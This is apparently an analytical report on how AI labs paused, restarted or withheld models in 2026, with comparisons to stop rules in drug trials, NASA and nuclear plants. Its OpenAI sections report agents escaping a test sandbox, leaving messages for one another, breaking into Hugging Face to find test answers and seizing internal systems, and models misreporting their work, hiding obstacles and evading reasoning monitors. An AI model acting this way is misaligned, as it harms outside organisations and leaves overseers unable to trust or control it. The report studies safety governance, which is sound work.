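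Anthropic used the same arrangement for version 5.1. By then, vetted individuals as well as organisations could apply for the less restricted form, and its abilities powered a security product for all of Anthropic's enterprise customers.

Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales of its best model. Since June, the blocks have also affected biologists and security specialists who have not gone through vetting. The company has not published an estimate of either effect. The April decision may have cost Anthropic less than it appears, because Project Glasswing brought good publicity and valuable customers, and the company was short of computing power and might have limited access anyway. Sales forecasts and computing plans from before the decision would show how much Anthropic thought it was giving up.

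The framework may still have helped indirectly. Fable's filters and the vetted access to Mythos closely resemble what Anthropic built for ASL-3 a year earlier. Anthropic says its policy has worked as a "forcing function" that made the company do difficult work on time. If so, a framework can matter most by making a lab build tools that executives later use against dangers the framework does not cover.

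### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The fullest account is *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users the truth about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

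Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", in which a model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but Jain said in a statement reported by CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work.

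Jain did not cite the Preparedness Framework in the published remarks, and the framework has no threshold for honesty towards users. OpenAI could still have made a case under it, since a model with dangerous hacking skills becomes riskier if it exceeds its permissions. The company instead referred to an internal bar, and has not published the scores a model needs to meet it.

OpenAI also had other reasons to hold the model back. A coding agent that misreports its work is a poor product, and many software companies would delay one even without a safety framework. The company had spent the summer explaining incidents in which its agents got into other organisations' systems. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that on the day of the announcement OpenAI apologised for its handling of one such incident in Australia. Donald Trump and the House Speaker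 were due to meet executives from the leading AI companies the next day.

So this decision is weaker evidence of the framework's influence than the ASL-3 decision is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company would hold back a model this flawed 80% of the time if its framework had no influence and 95% of the time if it did. An observer who was 50% confident that the framework mattered should be only about 54% confident after seeing the delay. For a costly safeguard that few customers want, the company might act 10% of the time without the framework's influence and 60% of the time with it, and the same observer should move to about 86%.

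OpenAI lost an autumn launch and the chance to present its new flagship at its annual developer conference, which began the day after the announcement. But GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old, was already available to customers, and there is no sign that OpenAI considered withdrawing it. On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute published results showing that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unprompted cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than two earlier OpenAI models, AFP reported.

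OpenAI still released smaller models in the family, including GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out on 26 October with the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after OpenAI held back its predecessor and days before Anthropic's stock market listing. At launch, GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra for both requests and answers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

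It is unclear whether the new model met the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra had missed. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers "blocker deception", in which a model hides an obstacle from the user. Passages quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* show that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. This resembles one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

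GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse than GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra, in which case holding it back and releasing its successor were consistent decisions. OpenAI could show this by publishing results for all three models on the same tests. If GPT-6.2 Astra scored no better than the model OpenAI held back, commercial pressure would be a more likely explanation for the release.

OpenAI added conditions by strengthening monitoring for misaligned behaviour, tightening containment during internal training and testing, and planning to limit the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a smaller, separately approved group.

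### Whether every model ships in the end

Critics can point out that these conditions mostly changed when and how a model reached the public. Opus 4 shipped with filters, a model stronger than Mythos Preview went on general sale within about two months, and customers had a new Astra within eight weeks. The developer wants to release the model and also judges whether its own safeguards are good enough, so it may come to accept whatever is ready by the launch date. thezvi concedes that GPT-6.2 Astra's monitoring and alignment checks "are not nothing" but doubts they would suffice when it mattered most.

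Filters also fail sometimes. Testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks against Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers. Anthropic fixed those, but it expected people to find new ones.

One argument for releasing a model late or under restrictions is that the frameworks were written to set conditions for release. OpenAI's rule for High models delays release only until the safeguards are ready. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy has allowed different protections for different users. That version required intensive attempts to break the safeguards before a general release, while access controls and monitoring could be enough for trusted customers. On this view, a scrapped model is often a sign that the lab did not build protections in time. Restricted release also preserves some of a model's benefits. Under Project Glasswing, software makers could use Mythos Preview to repair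 flaws while most attackers had no access to it.

The reply is convincing only if the safeguards work and the lab would withhold the model if they did not. The number of models released can't show whether both conditions hold, because a lab with excellent safeguards and a lab with a lenient review would both release nearly everything. Launches delayed because a safeguard failed its tests would be better evidence. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest public case of a lab dropping a finished model, but OpenAI dropped it because of its behaviour and did not say that its safeguards had failed a framework test.

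A lab could make a refusal to launch more credible by setting the conditions in advance. For instance, before testing a filter, the lab could announce how many universal jailbreaks experts would have to find in 1,000 hours for it to postpone the launch, then publish the number they found.

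## How OpenAI paused and restarted training in 2026

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after training it, but earlier in 2026 the company had also interrupted training itself. It paused training in July, after its models broke into another company's systems. On 28 August, it restarted the largest of the paused runs. Almost all the evidence comes from OpenAI, which published dates, engineering changes and some of the costs. That evidence covers what the company stopped much better than how its leaders reached each decision.

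### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released, and a more capable research prototype that it never planned to release. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. It left out the filters that protect its products to measure the most the models could do. The models' agents escaped and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for the answers to the test.

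A model tested with its refusals reduced is more dangerous than the version customers get, and these models also had fewer layers of protection.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious traffic. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' activity continued until an internal service failed on 4 July. After finding that agents had taken control of the service, responders took it offline and closed the gaps they knew about. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

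Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or did not act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The June failure came at the second of the six steps from a test result to a stopped job. The tool worked, and people examined what it had found and identified the cause. They seem to have been reassured by this, although the cause was that agents were doing something nobody had asked them to do. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand what the messages meant, so OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and reopened testing without knowing why the agents had used those faults.

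### Shutting the models down

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had got into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its data was safe. On 19 July a new alert reached OpenAI's responders at 12:03 UTC, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July they found evidence that OpenAI's models were involved, told Hugging Face, and blocked the test across the company. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July and wrote that it was imposing strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

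OpenAI's broadest pause came immediately after the incident. It paused inference (running a model to produce output) in its research clusters for frontier models whenever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. This affected training as well as testing, at least where models worked as agents, because in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt a task before the attempt can be scored.

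Shutting down the prototype took longer. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work on its model family and locked the weights. OpenAI says all training and inference on the prototype and its derivatives ended on 25 July. On 29 July staff found another saved version from the same family still in light use and shut that down too. Large labs keep many versions of each model, so a shutdown can miss any that staff haven't listed.

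OpenAI had already paused internal use of a model before it paused training in August. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that earlier tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, called the August pause the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. That seems right only for training.

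### Whether OpenAI had already crossed its own line

*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 25 July that outside critics argued OpenAI had already reached the point at which its framework required a halt. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the prototype appeared to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the threshold supported Calvin. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

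OpenAI did not answer the question. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. The company later named Astra as its first Critical model, implying that it had never rated the prototype Critical.

Johnson conceded that the threshold's wording left OpenAI some room to argue that it had not been met. One of its two conditions requires attacks "of all severity levels" on many systems, and the break-in may not have included the most severe kind. The break-in better fits the other condition, carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal, because nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI later wrote that the incident showed agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the threshold's wording. OpenAI's best reply is probably that the threshold describes a single model,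 while many agents running on two models carried out the attack, although the prototype carried out most of it.

On 7 August OpenAI treated Astra cautiously because it could not rule out Critical abilities. If it had applied that standard to the prototype on 21 July, it would probably have reached the same conclusion. This would have changed little for the prototype itself, since OpenAI had stopped all known work on it by 25 July. It would have mattered more for later models, because OpenAI would have had to explain, about two weeks sooner, what a Critical standard of protection was and whether work on similar models could continue without it.

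The critics also complained about the High level. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company uses a model with High cybersecurity abilities internally on a large scale. In February, OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need them, because the rule applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods. Johnson pointed out that the July models had worked alone for long periods. OpenAI could still answer that a sandbox test is not a large-scale internal deployment, a term OpenAI does not define.

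The framework's scope is also part of the problem. OpenAI applies it to every frontier model it plans to release, and to internal agents that substantially advance what its models can do. For other models in development, the company uses its forecasts to decide whether to test them. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release could therefore be among its most dangerous models and still get little attention under the framework.

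### The pauses in August

OpenAI did not publish a start date for its two-week pause in RL, but the pause probably began before the finding on Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI described the pause in the past tense but said its largest run "remains on hold". If the two weeks were over by then, they began by about 4 August. That same week, OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference said the company was deliberately slowing research to improve security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

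After the finding on Astra on the night of 6 August, OpenAI paused only the activities that did not meet its stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release. A White House official said that OpenAI had done this voluntarily.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August, by which time the rules differed by type of work. The two-week pause on RL for models intended for release had ended. The largest planned RL run was on hold while OpenAI ran smaller experiments to check how its models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Some Astra training and testing met the new standard and continued, but a "significant number" of jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity remained paused. Forlini reported that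 work on customer products continued.

OpenAI repeatedly stressed that Astra had nothing to do with the Hugging Face break-in. The technical report supports this, but it also describes an incident on 19 July in which a different prototype from Astra's family gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems. That prototype had gone through different post-training, the later stage that shapes much of a model's behaviour, so the incident is weak evidence of how Astra would have acted. It does help explain why OpenAI would have worried about models related to Astra before the test results arrived.

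Anthropic said its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Anthropic's record did not support such a confident comparison. The Next Web notes that the company had disclosed in July that three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Restarting one job at a time

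Soon after the July halt, OpenAI restored models' ability to run code in a more limited and secure way. Staff then reviewed each workload (a single training, testing or data job) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed more changes first. Mia Glaese said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that researchers had to wait "as long as it takes" for their jobs to meet the requirements before proceeding.

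During the restart, a job stayed off until someone cleared it. The usual default was to let a job run until someone stopped it, and under that default the on-call staff had left the June test running. With the default reversed, a slow review delayed research but did not increase the risk.

OpenAI set requirements in three areas:

- Code that a model writes has to run in a stronger sandbox, and so does any software that could be compromised while it handles a model's output.
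- Higher-risk jobs have no route to the internet that depends on a single barrier. Breaking into one job or one supporting service should not be enough to get out.
- OpenAI removed vulnerable services that many jobs had shared, reduced standing access rights, and began using its own models to test the barriers with simulated attacks.

The second requirement is the most important, because an earlier design with one weak point had just failed. As a hypothetical example, if two barriers each fail against a given attack 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. But a model that can get past one barrier is more likely to get past the next. If the second fails 20% of the time when the first has failed, both fail 1 time in 500. The risk of barriers failing together is why OpenAI wanted them to work in different ways, and why it added monitoring.

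Work involving Astra, and all other cybersecurity work, had to meet the strictest version of these rules. OpenAI moved safety and alignment jobs to the new environments first, which was sensible because it needed their results to decide whether the rest could restart. According to OpenAI, Astra also had to pass alignment tests that could block its use, and then go through an initial period of restricted access, before staff could use it widely as a coding agent.

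OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place for it, but still held back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI describes the large run as training for future versions of Astra, so pausing it may not have delayed the version released in September. The company has not published the scores or evidence it required before restarting, or said who approved the restart. In a technical report published two days before the restart, OpenAI still listed the authority to pause work and approve its return among the things it planned to clarify.

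### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI also changed how it responds to alerts. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

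If both steps take their full time, the activity stops about an hour after the system first detects it. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, a pause would have been due by 12:33, five hours before responders began stopping the tests. Agents gained further access to OpenAI's systems during those hours. The rule might also have changed the outcome on 27 June. Responders had an explanation for that alert, but they could not have called it false, because the activity was real.

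The rule makes sense even if most alerts turn out to be harmless. If a pause wastes $200,000 of computing and a real breach costs $50 million (both invented figures), pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach is above 0.4%. Few people could be 99.6% sure that an alert is harmless after half an hour with an unfamiliar log. Frequent false alarms could lead teams to clear alerts too quickly, and OpenAI has not published how often the top-priority alert goes off.

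"Expected to pause" is also weaker than an automatic stop. In August, OpenAI was still building a way to end tests when nobody answered a page. The Control Room system it introduced in November went further by letting a monitor send a job a stop command without waiting for a person.

The rule also depends on the monitors. Forlini notes that researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information.

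On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. It restarted on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

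That response was far better than the one in June, and the monitoring OpenAI had added worked as intended. But the escape happened only 23 days after OpenAI restarted its large run under the new requirements, so the company had probably overestimated its barriers when it decided to restart.

### What monitoring had missed, and what it cost

OpenAI admitted on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run and use of a model with tools, but had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Its two accounts of that work differ slightly. In the 18 August post, it listed internal deployments and frontier RL runs. In its technical report eight days later, it said monitoring had focused on staff using models for coding, rather than on research jobs. The difference matters because the break-in came from a research job.

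Pachocki gave a simpler reason why OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. The company had underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reports. A company that monitors models according to how dangerous it expects them to be will tend to miss the ones it has underestimated. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that closely watching agents' logs was basic practice, especially at the frontier.

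The new rule covers all RL and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI later replayed the July incident with the new system in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

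Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors. The Next Web called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. For every 100 units of monitored inference, OpenAI uses about 20 more on monitoring, or 17% of the combined total. Training also involves computing other than inference, so monitoring adds a smaller percentage to the whole run. If monitored inference made up half of a run's computing (a hypothetical share), monitoring would add 10%.

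The break-in investigation probably used between $4 million and $15 million of computing, according to experts who spoke to Fortune. OpenAI said that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Idle researchers and late models may have cost more than $15 million. OpenAI has not published a planned release date for Astra from which to measure the delay.

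### How OpenAI released Astra

When OpenAI made its formal Critical finding on 1 September, it also declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the partial pause began. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Other users could have Astra review code for security flaws but could not use it to create working attacks, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

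Some of the release terms came directly from the summer's work. OpenAI wanted to guard against both misuse by people and harmful actions the model takes without being asked. To address unrequested actions, it extended a version of its internal monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. If the monitor interrupts a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. For developers who access the model through their own software, the task stops. OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

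In a simulation based on the July test, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted systems outside its task in 56% of runs and Astra in none. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### The framework's words and the partial pause

The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level only until it has specified a Critical standard of protection, which it could do just by writing one down. But the framework also requires safeguards during development, so OpenAI must meet that standard in any work it resumes.

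On 7 August, the company listed the kinds of controls it was introducing, such as isolated test environments and better protection for model weights. On 18 August, it wrote that it had defined stronger requirements "over the subsequent weeks", so it probably did not have a complete standard on the day it announced the partial pause. A strict reader would conclude that all work on Astra should have stopped for at least some of that time.

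OpenAI can argue from the text of its framework that the duty to halt never applied to Astra. That duty applies when a model reaches Critical, and in August the company had said only that it could not rule this out. When it made the formal finding on 1 September, it declared the safeguards sufficient in the same post. The cautious August finding gave OpenAI a reason to act early, but it also let the company choose a milder response than the one it had promised for a confirmed finding.

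There are good reasons to prefer the milder response. Stopping everything would have stopped the tests that showed how dangerous Astra was, along with the safety research OpenAI needed for a restart. A job that cannot reach tools or other systems also poses much less of a cybersecurity risk than an agent that can. But a selective pause depends on the company being able to tell safe jobs from unsafe ones, and OpenAI had failed to do this in June. In August, independent reviewers could have checked its decisions about which jobs could continue. OpenAI planned to involve government agencies and safety organisations in testing Astra, but it did not announce any outside review of those decisions.

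The partial pause was probably a better safety measure than a complete halt with no plan for restarting, but it was less than most readers would have expected from the framework's wording. If OpenAI thinks a full halt is impractical, its promised rewrite of the framework should describe the selective pause it uses, including who decides which jobs continue.

### What drove each decision

OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" but part of a wider tightening of its standards. Some of the methods were in development before July, which supports this. But in September the company wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its infrastructure. OpenAI had a reason to play down the incident's role, because attributing the pause to its framework would make it look prepared, rather than draw attention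 to a failure.

| Decision | Most likely driver | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Halt to model use with code or internet tools, July | The incident | It came immediately afterwards, before any Critical finding |
| Shutdown of the prototype, by 29 July | The incident | OpenAI had not rated the prototype Critical |
| Two-week RL pause | The incident, with executives choosing the length | It probably began before the Astra finding, and no rule sets a length |
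| Pause of Astra jobs that missed the controls, 7 August | The framework | OpenAI cited it that day, and the new controls applied to Astra specifically |
| Hold on the largest run, to 28 August | Executive judgement | OpenAI published no test for restarting it |
| Limits on Astra's cybersecurity abilities, September | The framework | It requires safeguards against misuse before release |

Executives had a lot of freedom throughout. Sam Altman said the company was honouring a commitment to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. That commitment did not settle which runs to pause or whether two weeks was the right length. The public account of the early decisions barely mentions the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's framework allows the group to carry out an urgent review,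 but on 28 July the company was planning to bring the group the results once the investigation was complete. OpenAI was already briefing its board's safety committee regularly.

The incident and the framework also reinforced each other. By 7 August, OpenAI had spent more than two weeks building stronger isolation and monitoring, so applying them to Astra took much less work than it would have in June. If the break-in had not happened, OpenAI's research environment would have been much less secure when the Astra results arrived, and the company would have faced a longer halt and a stronger temptation to read the results generously. Without the framework, OpenAI would probably still have strengthened its systems after July, but it would have had less reason to tell the public that its next model might be in a new class of danger.

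OpenAI has disclosed four interruptions to its internal work during 2026. Three followed behaviour that staff or monitors had seen: the long-task model's failures, the Hugging Face break-in and the September escape. The fourth, the Astra pause, followed a capability finding. This pattern fits Mintzberg and Waters' umbrella strategy better than a planned one, although a lab is more likely to disclose a stop after an incident that outsiders already know about.

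## Why projects are hard to stop and how other industries write stop rules

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff traced a warning to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. People in other organisations have made similar choices about investments, drugs and spacecraft, and researchers have studied why. Some industries also routinely use written stop rules, which include several things that the AI labs' rules lack.

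### Escalation of commitment

In the best-known experiment on escalation of commitment (continuing to invest in a failing project), 240 business students played an executive at a struggling company (Staw, 1976, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*). Some chose which of two divisions would get an extra $10 million for research and development, while others read that somebody else had chosen. All of them then learned how the two divisions had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the divisions.

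Students who had made the first choice gave their division 64.8% of the new money (about $13 million) if they learned that the choice had gone badly, and 46.0% (about $9 million) if they learned that it had gone well. The difference was smaller when somebody else had made the first choice, so Staw concluded that people invest more to justify their own decisions.

Later researchers have had trouble repeating Staw's result. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reused his case but changed the decision to one about advertising or product design. In five of seven comparisons, students who got bad news did not reinvest more than students who got good news. In *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), 365 people received a Polish translation of Staw's text. They put more money into whichever division was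 doing well, regardless of who had made the first choice. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw.

Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that the students did not have enough information to know which division was the better investment. Putting more money into a losing division can be sensible, so the experiment showed a difference in behaviour but did not show that anyone made a mistake. The effect is probably real in some settings but much less dependable than its fame suggests.

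The research on remedies is thinner. Simonson and Staw (1992) cite two earlier studies in which people who set a limit in advance escalated less. In an experiment with 100 business students, McCain (1986) found that escalation was limited when other investments were available. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989) tested two common prescriptions in a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who did not make the first one, but none for reducing the risk of project failure.

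### Weak drugs that small firms keep testing

Drug development provides evidence from real firms spending their own money. A new drug goes through small Phase I trials, mostly for safety, then larger Phase II trials, which also test whether it works, and finally very large Phase III trials. In one sample of drugs from large companies, these phases cost an average of about $15 million, $24 million and $86 million. After each phase, the firm decides whether to pay for the next one.

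In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Guedj and Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared mature firms, which had many drugs, with early-stage firms, which had no approved product and usually one or two drugs in development.

| | Mature firms | Early-stage firms | Early-stage firms with large cash reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs moved from Phase I to Phase II within two years | 45.3% | 61.4% | 75.6% |
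| Patients whose tumours shrank in Phase II | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Drugs moved from Phase II to Phase III within three years | 34.9% | 13.6% | 3.2% |

If 100 drugs entered Phase I at each kind of firm, the early-stage firms would run more Phase II trials, but only about 8 of their drugs would reach Phase III, compared with about 16 from mature firms.

Guedj and Scharfstein explain this with a simple model. Let p be the chance that a Phase II trial succeeds, X the value of the drug if it does, I the cost of the trial and A what the firm could get for the drug now. Going ahead is worthwhile when pX − I is at least A. But managers of a firm with one drug may lose their jobs, or expertise that is useful nowhere else, if they drop it. If b is their private benefit from avoiding that loss, they go ahead when pX − I + b is at least A.

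Suppose a project would pay $200 million if it succeeded (X), needs another $24 million of investment (I), and would return $4 million if abandoned now (A). These figures are invented. The firm should continue if the chance of success is at least 14%. If its managers value keeping the project at $10 million, they will continue even when the chance is as low as 9%. The same formula also covers managers who are too optimistic.

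The study was observational, and the firms differed in other ways. Other researchers had found a similar pattern and attributed it to large firms' greater experience running trials. But inexperience doesn't easily explain why the firms with the most cash had the weakest results. A firm short of money has to persuade outside investors to pay for the next trial, and they can refuse.

Like McCain's experiment, this suggests that people give up a project more easily when they have others. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, because the company had other models to sell.

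### How NASA came to accept a warning sign

Managers can also continue because they no longer see a problem as a reason to stop. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had been finding erosion for years on the rubber O-rings that sealed these joints.

The original design of the space shuttle's booster joints did not allow for any O-ring erosion. After the first case, engineers concluded from their analysis that the joint could tolerate the damage, and approved the next flight. Later cases looked like evidence that the joint was behaving as expected. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares the engineers' record of past flights to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to fit each larger deviation. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger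 Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts how the sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book about the Challenger launch.

Safe flights made the shuttle program harder to stop. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before the Challenger disaster, and that record was reassuring. But if the true chance of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 on each flight, 24 safe flights in a row would still have happened about 38% of the time (0.96^24), so the record was not enough to distinguish a safe vehicle from a very dangerous one.

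NASA had a stop rule. In July 1985, after a backup O-ring eroded on one flight, it placed a formal launch constraint on later flights. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the manager who imposed the constraint also regularly waived it. The Commission's records list the flights for which he waived it and show that the matter was closed in December 1985, partly on the grounds that O-rings had survived erosion in tests.

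Before every launch, NASA also held a formal review meant to challenge the engineers' risk assessments. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains that the senior reviewers depended on the project groups for their information, so each level passed the same conclusion upwards and the review ratified it. She does not think anybody hid the erosion. People at the agency knew about it and had agreed that it was acceptable.

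The same thing happened with the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003. After a large piece struck another part of the vehicle in October 2002, managers twice postponed the deadline for fixing the problem, the second time until after Columbia's flight. In the same years NASA grounded the shuttles, sometimes for months, over faults such as damaged wiring that could clearly cause the loss of a vehicle, so it was able to stop when it recognised a danger. It failed to do so when a problem was ambiguous and the shuttle seemed to survive it.

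NASA's engineers knew what was happening to the O-rings without knowing why, and OpenAI's staff were in a similar position when they reopened testing in early July. But NASA's standards slipped over years and OpenAI's over about six weeks, and OpenAI did stop after the break-in. The comparison therefore fits the June alert better than it fits the company as a whole.

### Repair clocks in nuclear plants

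The licence of a US nuclear plant lists the equipment that must work while the reactor runs. These requirements are called limiting conditions for operation, and the regulator, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote them mainly to preserve backups. Safety systems come in duplicate so that one failure cannot disable them. When a duplicate fails, the operators have a limited time to restore it, so the rule takes effect well before any accident.

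One nuclear plant must keep two outside power connections and four diesel generators ready. If some of these fail, its NRC licence gives the operators up to 72 hours from the first failure to restore them all, and less for worse combinations of failures. If they miss the limit, they have 12 hours to reach hot shutdown and another 24 to reach cold shutdown, so the plant must be in cold shutdown within 108 hours of the first failure unless they repair the equipment first. The control-room staff don't need a committee to decide whether the situation is dangerous, because the licence already specifies what they must do.

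The time limits get shorter as the danger grows. When both of a plant's diesel generators are out, NRC documents allow only 2 hours for repair. They do not require an immediate shutdown, because suddenly losing the plant's output could destabilise the electricity grid, which powers the plant's own safety equipment, and so cause the accident the rule is meant to prevent. At another plant, if one of the start-up transformers is lost, the operators must tell the NRC within 4 hours and repair the transformer within 24, or else cut the reactor to about 30% power.

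NRC guidance also specifies when operators can end a required shutdown. Under the general shutdown rule, which gives them 37 hours to get from full operation to cold shutdown, they can end it if the equipment works again, if they have completed the actions that the licence requires in place of it, or if another repair time limit applies and has not run out. That limit counts from the original failure, so operators do not gain time by entering and leaving the shutdown rule.

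A time limit on each repair doesn't limit the total time a plant goes without full backup, because failures can overlap. Suppose a nuclear plant's backup generator fails on day 0 and returns on day 7. An outside power line fails on day 6 and returns on day 9, and the generator fails again on day 8. No single repair has run over its limit, yet the plant has been without full backup since day 0. One NRC licence page therefore adds a cap of 14 days from the first failure. The TSTF, an industry task force on these licence conditions, has proposed changes to the standard versions of such caps.

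Operators can also get longer limits. The NRC page with the 14-day cap has a temporary note that doubles one 7-day limit while workers clean a fuel tank, provided that the generator's smaller tank stays above its alarm level. NRC staff also prepared a model licence amendment that would lengthen the limit for one containment cooling system from 72 hours to 7 days. Such changes could loosen the rules step by step, much as happened at NASA. But the NRC has to approve them in public, with written reasons, whereas one NASA manager could waive his own constraint flight by flight.

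### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Doctors running a large trial often want to look at the results before the end, because patients may be getting a harmful drug or missing a good one. But checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If researchers test a useless drug once, at the usual 5% significance level, they will wrongly find an effect 5% of the time. That rises to about 14% if they check the accumulating data five times and stop at the first positive result.

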